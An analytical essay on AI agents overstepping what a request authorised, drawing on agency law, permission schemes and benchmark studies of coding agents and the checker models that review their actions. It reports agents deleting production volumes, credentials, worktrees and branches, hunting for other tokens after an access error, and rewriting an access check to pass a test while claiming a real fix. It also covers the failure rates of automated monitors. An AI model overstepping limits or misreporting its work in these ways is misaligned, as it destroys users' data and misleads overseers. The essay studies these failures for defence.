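Permission settings don't reliably show what a deployer meant to allow. The company in the example never meant the subagent to delete a production disk. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that needs two read-only tools to summarise the issues in one GitHub repository. If its user has connected it with one of GitHub's older, broad tokens, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and they work in any repository the user can access. Parkinson and colleagues also cite an analysis of cloud accounts in which identities used only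 1% of their permissions. Microsoft adds that access to several systems can look low-risk when each system is considered separately but still allow a combination of actions that nobody authorised as a whole.

Even perfect settings would not make the third premise true. If every tag were correct, the subagent could still delete any unattached staging volume at any time, because a standing permission remains until somebody removes it. An engineer who asks for the removal of one old test disk has not authorised the removal of all the others. The argument fails for the mistagged volume because the settings were wrong, but it can fail even in a well-run account if the subagent deletes more than the engineer requested.

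Outsiders have a good reply, which is that a provider should be able to rely on the customer's settings because the customer chose them and could have corrected them. AWS receives a request and a credential. It doesn't see the engineer's message to the orchestrator and can't practically find out what the company wanted. If customers could disown a deletion by citing an undisclosed intention, no provider could safely carry out automated requests. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* (2026), a proposal from the network company Cloudflare, similarly advises deployers to express intent in the prompt but never to rely on it as a boundary.

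This reply is a convincing defence of the provider, but it does not show that the subagent did what the engineer wanted. The company can investigate that using messages AWS never saw. The reply helps the maker of the agent product much less, because its software did receive the engineer's words. The reply is also weaker if the provider gave customers no fair chance to see or limit what a credential could do, which is Crane's complaint about Railway.

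### Finer permissions

Restricting an agent's permissions prevents some damage. Kaya and colleagues compared full access with the restricted setup for each database, running 432 trials of each. On Valkey, the number of trials with permanent loss of original records fell from 48 to zero, because the restricted identity could not run the commands that empty a database. On PostgreSQL, the number was 21 under both setups. The restricted identity there could not remove a table but could still delete its rows, as many ordinary applications must. In 6 of 36 trials of one task, agents deleted rows from a table after the database blocked commands to empty or remove it.

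Several proposals from 2026 would fit permissions to the task instead of the agent. In Silverlock's model, somebody writes a template for each kind of task, such as permission to read three named tables for ten minutes. The system then takes the intersection

$$C = T \cap U \cap A,$$

where $T$ is what the template allows, $U$ is what the user may do and $A$ is what the agent may do. The owners of the resources can restrict $C$ further, and nothing can widen it while the task runs. AWS already offers a simpler version, in which a program requests a temporary session whose permissions are the intersection of a role's policy and a narrower one for that session.

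Intersecting the permissions would have protected the production volume only if at least one set had excluded it. If the template, the engineer's permissions and the subagent's permissions all relied on the "staging" tag, all three would have allowed access to the volume. The model also works only if the agent cannot bypass the checks. Silverlock therefore wants deployers to control network traffic as well as tool calls, which might stop an agent from sending a token it has found directly to a provider.

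Parkinson and colleagues propose making extra access temporary and limiting it with a budget. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow others from a range set by its owner. Borrowing uses up the budget, at a rate that rises with the power of the permission, with repeated requests and with how close the agent is to a forbidden combination of permissions. They weight read access at 1, write access at 3 and administrative access at 9. In their simulation, an agent repairs a failed software build by reading the code first and borrowing write access only when it is ready to make the change. It uses 93 units of its budget and holds write access for 6 minutes. Borrowing read and write access together for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units.

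The numbers are illustrative, and the scheme aims to limit how long an agent holds power, which does little to prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds. Parkinson and colleagues accept that their budget limits exposure rather than harm, and say that any power whose misuse can't be undone should be forbidden or require approval for each use.

The price is also meant to influence the agent's choices, and some evidence suggests that information about privilege can do this. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that many models pick a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, or switch to it after a temporary failure. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran that paper's benchmark of 544 simulated scenarios on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* Adding each tool's privilege to its description reduced over-privileged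 choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format did not help. On most models, though, the privilege information mainly delayed the switch to a more powerful tool until the ordinary tools had failed. Combining this information with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. In the best configuration, the share of scenarios that the agent completed without a risky tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

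Side effects need a different remedy. Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts", which would describe everything a tool operation may read, send or change, so that software could compare these effects with the approved policy before the operation runs. A contract for Railway's old delete operation would have had to mention the backups. If its writer forgot them, the check would miss them. Someone would also have to revise the contract whenever the tool changed.

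Rashidi found no access-control paper in the review that dealt with agents taking permitted steps nobody had requested. The enforcement mechanisms the review covers also don't address mistakes in the policy. The colleague's wrong tag had the effect of such a mistake, and the newer proposals wouldn't catch it either unless somebody checked what was on the disk.

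## What the request authorised

The permission settings don't show what the engineer wanted, so the company with the mistagged volume has to work out from the request what the engineer meant to authorise. People who hire other people face the same problem. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's observation that someone entrusted with power over another person's affairs can use it for more purposes than they are allowed to.

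### Why requests leave things out

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, point out that users rarely list what an agent must not do. They gave four coding agents a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two of the files were rubbish and two belonged to the project. The fifth, `.env.old`, sounded like rubbish but held the only copy of the production credentials, and three of the four agents deleted it. Qu and colleagues call this an overeager action, meaning a step beyond what the user explicitly or implicitly authorised, taken while completing a harmless request.

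A user could avoid this by opening every file first and listing the ones to keep, but that is most of the work of tidying up. Users also can't exclude things they have forgotten or never knew about. The engineer in the mistagged-volume case, for example, had no reason to make an exception for a production volume with the wrong tag.

Other limits seem too obvious to mention. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets (numbered work items), without saying whose files. The test's answer key allows deleting only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting somebody else's, and the software that checks its actions approved. Across three coding agents, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request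 nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. The benchmark is deliberately vague, so the share is probably lower in everyday use, but the omissions are ordinary ones, such as whose files or which environment the user means.

### Three tests

At least three tests could be used to decide what a request authorised. A literal test is based only on the words of the request. An intention test is based on what the user had in mind. A reasonable-agent test is based on what a sensible agent would have understood from the words and the user's known aims.

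A user and an agent can interpret even a three-word request differently. In Mergify's *The day my AI agent deleted 29 git worktrees*, a developer describes telling Anthropic's Claude "Yeah go ahead" about a set of worktrees, which are separate working copies of a code project. The developer meant for Claude to find the stale ones and perhaps show a list. Claude deleted all of them, along with unfinished work that existed nowhere else.

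Taken literally, "go ahead" allows whatever Claude had just proposed. The developer meant to allow no deletions, at least until there was a list. What a reasonable agent would have understood depends on the proposal, but the command itself contained a strong hint, because Git, the version-control software, normally refuses to remove a worktree that contains uncommitted changes. Claude had overridden that refusal for an earlier removal, where the folder was already gone, and kept overriding it for the rest. Even an agent that took "go ahead" as approval for deletion had little reason to think it covered uncommitted changes.

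### Express and implied authority

American law has long dealt with incomplete instructions to human agents. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) summarises the rules for one person acting for another. Under section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), an agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". In both cases, the authority depends on what the agent reasonably understands when deciding how to act.

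Open Casebook, a free legal textbook, defines express authority as what the principal directly told the agent to do, and implied authority as the acts necessary and incidental to doing it. A driver told to take a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf. Someone Paul hires to buy first-edition gaming books may sign a purchase contract for him. But if the seller bullied Paul at school and has slipped in a clause that sends Paul's claims about the bullying to arbitration, the agent has no authority to accept that clause.

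Section 2.02 also sets out how to judge an agent's reading of its instructions. If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning counts, even if an outsider would read the phrase differently. Otherwise, a form of the reasonable-agent test applies, and the phrase means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean, given the context and the agent's duty to the principal.

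*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) illustrates the standard with an office errand. At three in the afternoon, a boss tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. The boss didn't mention couriers or prices, but given the urgency, the assistant probably had implied authority to choose FedEx.

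A literal test would leave the driver without petrol. An intention test would make the assistant bear the cost of a preference the boss never mentioned, because a principal must reimburse an agent only for expenses within the agent's authority. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) vary the example by having the boss set a $100 limit, in which case an assistant who spends $150 may owe the other $50. The reasonable-agent test lets the assistant work out whether spending is authorised before making it, and it gives the boss a reason to give clear instructions. According to the Restatement's commentary, a principal who grants wide discretion may later regret it but is still bound if the agent acted reasonably.

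### Underspecified goals

Computer scientists call the same difficulty underspecification. Desai and Riedl start from the textbook model of a rational agent, in which a programmer gives the machine a fully specified objective. This works for a chess program that can perceive only the board and move only the pieces. If the program could also act outside the game, it might distract its opponent or take extra computing power while still pursuing the objective its programmer set. In the real world, nobody can write an objective that rules out every unwanted way of achieving it. For example, they note that a self-driving car whose only aim is safety could stay in the garage.

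Riedl and Desai, in their earlier paper, compare this incomplete objective with instructions whose gaps implied authority has to fill. In their example, an agent buys groceries, including eggs, just after a bird flu outbreak. The agent probably has implied authority to look for the best price, but the user never said whether eggs are worth buying at any price.

The parallel does not extend to what keeps an agent within its authority. A human agent consents to the relationship, owes the principal loyalty and may be liable for overstepping. Software does not consent, and Desai and Riedl point out that it does not understand penalties as a person does. The standard model in computer science also has no counterpart to the duty of loyalty. However, engineers can build software that has to report certain information, while a person under the same duty could keep quiet. Desai and Riedl therefore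 treat agency law as a description of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and engineers must then find technical ways to do so. One can similarly use section 2.02 to interpret requests without settling whether software can be a legal agent.

### Four requests

Under all the tests, Lemkin's request did not authorise Replit's agent to delete his database, because he had told it to change nothing without his approval. The tests agree less often about the mistagged volume and the three cases in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that Anthropic adapted from an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. The table shows whether the request authorised the action under each test.

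| Request and action | Literal | Intention | Reasonable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove unused volumes in staging; the agent deletes a mistagged production volume | Depends on the meaning of "in staging" | No | Perhaps, if the tag was the only clue |
| "Clean up old branches"; the agent deletes branches on the shared server | Yes | Probably not | Not without asking |
| "Cancel my job"; the agent picks the job with the closest name | Only if it is the user's job | Only if it is the right job | No, even if the guess is right |
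| A task stops at an access error; the agent searches for another token | No | The user probably never thought about it | No, unless somebody had pointed the agent to one |

For the mistagged volume, the literal test depends on what "in staging" and "unused" mean, and both are vague. The request covers the production volume if "in staging" means "tagged as staging", but not if it means the test environment itself. A volume without a server may be abandoned, or somebody may be keeping it for the data, so it isn't clearly "unused". The engineer's intention is clearer. They never thought about this volume, but they certainly didn't want to lose production data.

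Under the reasonable-agent test, a lot depends on what else the subagent could see. The company marks its environments with this tag and relies on it in its own access policy, so an agent with no other evidence could reasonably trust it. The request would then have authorised a deletion that nobody wanted. But this subagent could read the whole account. If the volume's name was "prod-bookings", or a production server had been using it until that morning, a sensible engineer would have stopped. Section 2.02 covers circumstances the agent has notice of, and it is arguable whether that includes facts the subagent could have looked up in a second but didn't. Since the deletion was permanent and there was no snapshot, it seems fair to expect the subagent to have checked.

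Branches are separate lines of work in a code project, and they can exist on the user's own computer or on a shared server. In Anthropic's case, the agent listed the remote branches, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a delete command. Remote branches are still branches, so the agent passes the literal test, although it is unclear how old a branch must be to count as "old". Anthropic objects that the user may have meant only the local ones, and that the deletion was irreversible. A reasonable agent would also consider that colleagues might need the remote branches. But if the user had just been complaining about clutter on the shared server, the same four words could well authorise the deletion.

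The "job" in "cancel my job" is a program running on a shared cluster of computers. The agent picked a job with a similar name and tried to delete it, and Anthropic notes that the job could have belonged to someone else. If the agent had guessed correctly, the cancellation would have passed the literal and intention tests. It would still have failed the reasonable-agent test, because the agent had no good grounds for believing that this was the right job. The agent would not have needed to guess if the user had owned only one running job.

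The agent in the last case met an access error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other API tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did. If the request didn't mention tokens, a literal test rules out this search, but it also rules out reading the error message. The agent's best argument is that finding a working token looks "necessary" under section 2.02, because it could not finish the job without one. But a driver whose fuel card stops working doesn't gain authority to use a card from a colleague's desk. The error was a sign that somebody might have limited the agent's access on purpose, and as Anthropic says, the other tokens might have been meant for a different task.

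### Objections to the tests

After a loss, users have an incentive to remember their request as narrower than it was, and they needn't be lying. The engineer will sincerely say that they only wanted obvious junk deleted. If the subagent had made the same sort of guess about a volume that nobody needed, the engineer would probably have called it good work. Desai and Riedl explain that, in contract law, nobody could rely on agents if principals could keep the profitable deals and disown the bad ones. The intention test is therefore weak when the only evidence is what the user says afterwards, and much stronger when a message or ticket from before the loss shows what the user wanted.

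Researchers can avoid hindsight by using an answer key written in advance, but the key that Yang and colleagues used contains rules that nobody had told the agent. An action could therefore count as out of scope even if a sensible engineer with the same information would have thought it was fine. They acknowledge that knowing a file belongs to a colleague rules it out only if the request covers just the user's own files. Their 132 actions show how often agents missed an unstated intention, and some of those misses may have been reasonable.

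The reasonable-agent test has its own weakness, because nobody has settled what "reasonable" means for software. The Restatement calls for the care "normally exercised by agents in similar circumstances". If that meant the care AI agents normally take, guessing would be reasonable, because *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that vague instructions mostly make agents guess, and that more than half of runs crossed a boundary.

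A better standard is what a competent engineer would have understood, given the same messages and the same read access. Applying it doesn't require deciding whether software believes anything. The comparison is imperfect, because an engineer who has worked at the company for years knows which labels to distrust, while software can inspect hundreds of volumes in the time it takes a person to open one. It seems right to expect more checking from the software and less local knowledge. Engineers will disagree about hard cases, but people also disagree about what a reasonable human assistant would do, and courts still use that standard.

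But the standard can't change the agent's behaviour by itself. A human assistant may hesitate to spend $150 partly because they might have to pay some of it back. That prospect doesn't deter software, so a developer has to build in the hesitation. Desai and Riedl suggest research into when an agent should ask what a request covers, and when it should ask for confirmation just before acting.

Besides the user's request, an agent usually has a system prompt, a set of standing rules that the deployer or the product's maker writes in advance and the user may never see. *AI Agents are not ready* warns that these layers of control can contain commercial or other preferences that diverge from the user's interests. Desai and Riedl imagine a user who asks an agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. The agent pays $350, although another shop sells the identical model for $300, because the company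 behind the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. The purchase meets the literal request, but the user would hardly have agreed to it. Desai and Riedl also cite the rules OpenAI published for its models in February 2025, under which a deployer's instructions outranked the user's. They argue that an agent that follows its deployer's orders to steer customers away from a competitor would legally be the deployer's agent, not the user's.

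Inside a company, the conflict is usually milder. If a standing rule forbids deleting any volume without a snapshot, the engineer can't authorise an exception unless the company lets them, and a reasonable agent would read the request with that rule in mind. Rules that loosen the limits are harder. If the company itself instructs agents, in its system prompt, to finish clean-ups without asking, its complaint about the lost volume is weaker. But if the vendor wrote that line and nobody at the company knew about it, it isn't an instruction from the principal. Open Casebook gives the example of an assistant who, because of a magazine article, buys the boss a coffee and has the seller bill the boss. The assistant probably has no actual authority, since the idea didn't come from the boss.

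### A stricter rule

Anthropic uses a stricter rule in auto mode, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code in which a second model checks risky actions in place of the user. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that it would switch the feature on by default for several of its paid plans. The checking model treats everything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a batch deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction.

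Anthropic doesn't apply the rule to every action. If it did, agents would have no implied authority. The driver would have to phone the office before buying petrol, and an agent couldn't open a log that the user hadn't named. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, and it makes exceptions for routine steps, such as installing software packages that the project already lists. The agent still has implied authority, but mostly in the form of a list that Anthropic writes in advance and customers can adjust.

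In a sample of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. The agent usually needs just one more attempt after a wrong block, because it learns the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the agent stops and a person has to step in. If it is running without anyone to ask, the software ends the process. The 0.4% figure comes from general coding work. In a clean-up, where almost every important step is a deletion, the agent would presumably have to stop and ask far more often. *Governing AI Agents* notes more generally that asking for clarification burdens the principal and can undermine the value of delegating.

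The strict rule still requires interpretation, because somebody has to decide whether the user has "said otherwise". In most of the failures Anthropic examined, the checking model detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A user might say "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, without mentioning a force-push, which can overwrite shared history. The model could still treat the request as approval for one.

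The strict rule works better for deciding whether to go ahead than for judging the action later. Before a permanent deletion, asking the user a question may take a minute and save a database. Applied afterwards, though, the rule would put nearly every choice of target outside the agent's authority, including those that turned out well, however careless the request had been. The reasonable-agent test is fairer at that stage because it considers both what the user said and what the agent could see.

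In the mistagged-volume case, the subagent chose the volumes itself, so the strict rule would have required it to show the engineer a list before deleting anything. The list would have included the production volume, tagged "staging", and the engineer might have recognised it. But if they had skimmed the list and approved it, the vendor could now point to an approval that named the volume the company lost.

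## How reliably people and software can judge scope

An engineer who skims and approves a list of volumes is judging scope, as is a checking model that allows a deletion. After a loss, somebody will probably cite such an approval as proof that the action was authorised. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how often these judgements are right, which researchers and vendors have begun to measure.

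### How often agents overstep

Qu and colleagues, whose tidy-up test ended with three of four agents deleting a file of production credentials, also built a much larger benchmark. They call an operation $op$ overeager if

$$op \notin A \;\wedge\; \left(\Delta\Sigma_{op}^{\text{write}} \neq \varnothing \;\vee\; \Delta\Sigma_{op}^{\text{read}} \cap R_{\text{sensitive}} \neq \varnothing\right).$$

Here $A$ is the set of actions that the user's prompt authorises. The first condition in the brackets holds if the operation changed anything, and the second if it read from any of the listed sensitive places, such as the user's command history. An agent that considers deleting a file but does not delete it is therefore not overeager.

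The definition leaves only $A$ imprecise, and that is the part people argue about. Qu and colleagues settled $A$ in advance by writing "traps" for each of 500 scenarios, and they counted a run as overeager if the agent triggered at least one. In one scenario, a user says a test is failing with the message "unauthorized" and asks the agent to make it pass. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, rewrote the program's access check to let everyone in and reported that it had found and fixed the cause.

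The researchers did about 7,500 runs with four coding products and six models. They also tested whether stating the authorised scope changes what agents do, using 76 separate scenarios, each written with and without such a statement but otherwise identical. Claude Code with the model GLM-4.6 overstepped in none of the 76 scenarios with the statement and in 13 (17.1%) without it. With Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 3.9% with the statement and 15.8% without it.

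The effect was much smaller in the main benchmark, where Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios that gave no indication of scope and 11.8% of those that explicitly marked something as out of scope. That difference could easily be chance. Qu and colleagues describe the 76 scenarios behind the 17.1% figure as hand-picked and especially sensitive to this kind of change. Results on those scenarios were also unstable, since a second round without the statement, using MiniMax-M2.7, gave 6.6% where the first had given 21.1%. The 17.1% is evidence that a few lines about scope can change an agent's behaviour a great deal, but not of how much they usually do.

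The product around the model seemed to matter more. Agents overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, depending on the model, and in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs in OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues describe as asking before it continues. OpenHands completed slightly more of the tasks than the others, so its lower rates did not come from doing less work. The researchers had switched off confirmation prompts in all four products, so no person refused any risky steps. The rates therefore describe unattended agents, and Claude Code might do better with its permission checks on.

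A follow-up by the same group, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reversed the ranking. It paired the four products with five models, ran each pair 500 times and classed 19.5% of the 10,000 runs as overeager. Rates ranged from 4.8% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5. OpenHands now had the highest average rate of the four products, at 36%. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of its OpenHands runs in the first study and 42.8% in the second.

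The new method differs in ways that raise the rates. SNARE tests each agent more often on the kinds of scenario in which it has already overreached. It adds pressure to the scenarios, for example by telling the agent that a demo starts in five minutes. It also counts a run as overeager if the agent adds or removes any file without being asked, even if the user would have been happy with the change. Qu and colleagues therefore warn that their figures show how often SNARE can provoke overreach, not how often it happens in ordinary work.

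Neither ranking is enough to call one product more careful than another, but both studies found that the choice of product matters more than the choice of model. In SNARE, the product accounted for 56% of the explained variation between product-model pairs and the model for 21%, with the rest due to particular combinations of the two. Before blaming the model for an overeager deletion, a company should also examine the software around it.

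More capable models do not necessarily overstep their permissions less often. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted route to the goal and a tempting forbidden shortcut. The six models that completed at least 90% of the tasks crossed a boundary in 43% to 61% of their runs. The model that overstepped least often, in 3% of runs, completed only 27% of the tasks, so it may have stayed within bounds largely because it got little done. The shortcuts were mostly avoidable, since at least one run succeeded without them on 86% of the tasks. Most of the overstepping consisted of reading more data than the task allowed, which is less alarming than deleting a database. Because every task included a temptation, the rates are a poor guide to how often models overstep in everyday use.

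### The problem with answer keys

All these rates depend on somebody having decided beforehand where the boundary lies. Qu and colleagues checked their decisions by asking two people to label 50 of the runs. The two agreed on 44, or 88%, but people who label at random also agree some of the time. One rater had called 15 runs overeager and the other 19, so chance alone would have produced agreement on about 55%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, gives the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

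$$\kappa = \frac{0.88 - 0.55}{1 - 0.55} \approx 0.73.$$

By the usual conventions this is good agreement, though the raters could see the benchmark's verdict on each run, which may have drawn them towards the same answer. They still disagreed on six of the 50 runs, even though they had nothing at stake. The benchmark's automatic rules flagged 25 of the runs, and the raters upheld 19 of those flags in their combined verdict. The six flags they rejected all came from one type of scenario, in which they thought the agent's action was defensible in context.

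Other benchmarks have similar problems. Cao and colleagues commissioned an audit of 20 of their tasks, which found that the success criteria were valid in only 14. SNARE's software may add the phrase "Feel free to clean up anything else" to a prompt, but doing so does not change the traps. A user who had written that would have little reason to complain if the agent cleaned up something else.

In a real dispute, no one has established in advance what the request covered, and the people who would have to decide want different answers. The benchmarks can show that agents often go beyond what a careful outsider would consider the request, but not whether the storage subagent did so when it deleted a volume that carried the right tag.

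### When software does the checking

In results Anthropic reported in March 2026, the checking model in Claude Code's auto mode blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It also let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions, or about nine, mostly because it treated a loosely related request, or the approval of an earlier action, as consent.

At Anthropic's rates, the checker approves 17% of overeager actions and blocks 0.4% of ordinary ones. Suppose that a company's agents take 10,000 ordinary actions and 30 overeager ones. The checker would block about 40 of the ordinary actions and 25 of the overeager ones. Only five of its nearly 10,000 approvals would be wrong, mainly because overeager actions are rare. That high accuracy is poor evidence about a deletion that people are disputing because it did damage. If the deletion was overeager, the relevant figure is the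 17% of overeager actions that the checker approves.

That figure rests on only 52 cases, so a standard 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed. The cases also come from a single company, whose staff may phrase requests differently from other people.

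Anthropic's checker could have missed fewer overeager actions, but it would have blocked more ordinary ones. Its quick first stage missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flags, which removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some actions that the first stage had correctly blocked.

OpenAI reports similar results for its own product, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reviews Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox, the restricted area in which Codex may work freely. The reviewer approved 99.1% of these requests in real use at OpenAI and refused 90.3% of invented overeager actions.

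Outside researchers got much worse results in November 2026, with newer models. Yang and colleagues gave three products 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. The checkers approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Codex's checker blocked 7% of the out-of-scope actions and 10% of the in-scope ones, and Qwen Code's blocked 20% and 31%. The differences between the rates for out-of-scope and in-scope actions are within the range of chance, so the test gives no good evidence that any of the three checkers could distinguish them.

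The decisions were not very consistent either. Over three rounds, Claude Code's checker approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 out-of-scope actions. Replacing the checking models with stronger ones did not help Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's wrong approvals fell from 10 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage and the product treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 harmless actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

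The vendors' results probably differ from those of Yang and colleagues mostly because the tests covered different kinds of action. OpenAI's invented cases involve sending data where it shouldn't go, weakening security or doing something irreversible, all of which look dangerous no matter who asked for them. Yang and colleagues mostly tested ordinary operations on the wrong target, such as deleting a colleague's old files instead of the user's own. Many of the misses are understandable because most of the rules were unstated, but a checker that is good at recognising dangerous actions can evidently still be poor at judging whether an action is within scope.

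*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) suggests that models too may learn from safety training to avoid harmful outcomes more than to stay within what the user authorised.

### What changes when the scope is stated

Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests. One rule let the agent delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a user called alex and were part of one named component. The table shows the share of overeager or out-of-scope actions that each product's checker approved.

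| Test | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own test | 17% | 10% | – |
| Yang and colleagues, scope not stated | 54% | 93% | 80% |
| Yang and colleagues, same actions with scope stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |

The checkers also blocked fewer authorised actions, at most 3%. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules in their instructions, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in exactly the right state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code.

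Codex's checker did not always enforce the rules it was given, and sometimes approved actions that it had itself rated as poorly authorised. It rates each action for how well the request authorises it and for how risky it is. In one round, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low rating for authorisation. Of those 76, it blocked all the actions it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually on the ground that the action was small or reversible.

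Stating the scope may also work less well when exceeding it would help the agent succeed. *ScopeBench* (2026) covers penetration tests, in which a client asks for an attempt to break into its systems and says which ones are off limits. Agents broke these limits in 4.4% to 32.2% of trials. A forbidden machine may offer the easiest way in, whereas an agent doing a clean-up gains nothing by deleting a colleague's files.

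It is hard to know whether an agent that obeys a stated scope has understood it. Qu and colleagues suspect that agents simply match the statement's text, and they consider a benchmark that spells out the boundary a poor test of whether an agent can infer one. Yang and colleagues' rules require a bit more than matching, because the agent must find out which files meet the stated conditions. But these rules were complete and correct because they were derived from the answer key. The researchers did not test the partial or mistaken rules that a busy engineer is likely to write.

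Whether the agent understands a rule or only matches its wording matters for the mistagged volume, though it may not matter to a user who wants to avoid damage if the rule is right. If the engineer had written "delete only volumes tagged staging", an agent that followed the text perfectly would still have deleted the production volume. "Delete only volumes that belong to the staging environment" would have protected it only if the agent had treated the tag as evidence and looked for other evidence too.

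A checker would also need evidence of who owns a job, because the command to cancel it often contains just an ID number. The checkers in Claude Code and Qwen Code did not read the earlier results that showed the owner. In a separate comparison by Yang and colleagues, checking models that knew the rules approved 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without seeing these results and 4% when they could see them. A request to delete a volume by its ID is hard to judge for the same reason.

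### When people do the checking

An alternative is to ask a person before each risky step. Anthropic published a comparison of the two approaches in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it.

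The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The checking model blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the model would have allowed, so adding a human reviewer as attentive as the testers would have raised the number caught from 937 to just 943.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline usually called approval fatigue. (This 17% is the testers' success rate, whereas the 17% from March is the checker's failure rate.) The checker's performance did not change with session length.

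One reason for caution about the comparison is that the testers were working on somebody else's project in a test environment and had little to lose. An engineer about to delete a volume from the company's account might read more carefully. Another is that Anthropic sells the product that the result favours. But its usage data suggest that inattention is common outside the laboratory too. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, although they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate is expected, but it also gives people little practice in rejecting them.

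Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The sample also included only flagged sessions, and a model graded them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which makes sense only if they review more carefully than the testers did.

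The planted commands tested whether people notice danger. People did better, but still not well, in a study that tested whether they notice when an action is out of scope. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget, went beyond the assigned tasks. People who reviewed every action blocked an average of 59.6% of these seven. A second group reviewed only the actions that a model had flagged. The model flagged all seven, but people in this group still approved 46% of them.

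A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category of action, such as spending money or deleting things. This group blocked the least. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions when prompted. Yan extended recruitment for this group alone, so the three groups are not perfectly comparable, but standing rules clearly did not spare people the decision.

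Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Of the people who approved every action individually, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had asked for. They may have missed that the call was outside the task, or they may have thought it was a good idea. Yan's answer key marks the call as overreach either way, but in the second case the approval itself extended the assistant's authority, so it would be odd to count it as an error.

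Approval prompts often don't tell people enough to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effects. For example, a prompt to run a script called `setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

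*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of judging each step. That could be a better use of their time, but a quick deletion would be over before they could interrupt it.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, and that a permission system shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference. Anthropic's checker made a similar mistake when it treated one approval as consent to a later action. An investigator reading an agent's log after a loss could also misread approvals this way.

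If the company in the mistagged-volume case had required the engineer to approve each deletion, the approval record would prove that the engineer had a chance to stop the deletion. It would be better evidence of what they meant to authorise if the prompt had given the volume's name, its age and the server that last used it. The record would be very weak evidence if the prompt had shown only an ID and the tag "staging", and had come after fifty others. Whether the engineer can fairly be held responsible for a careless click is a separate question.

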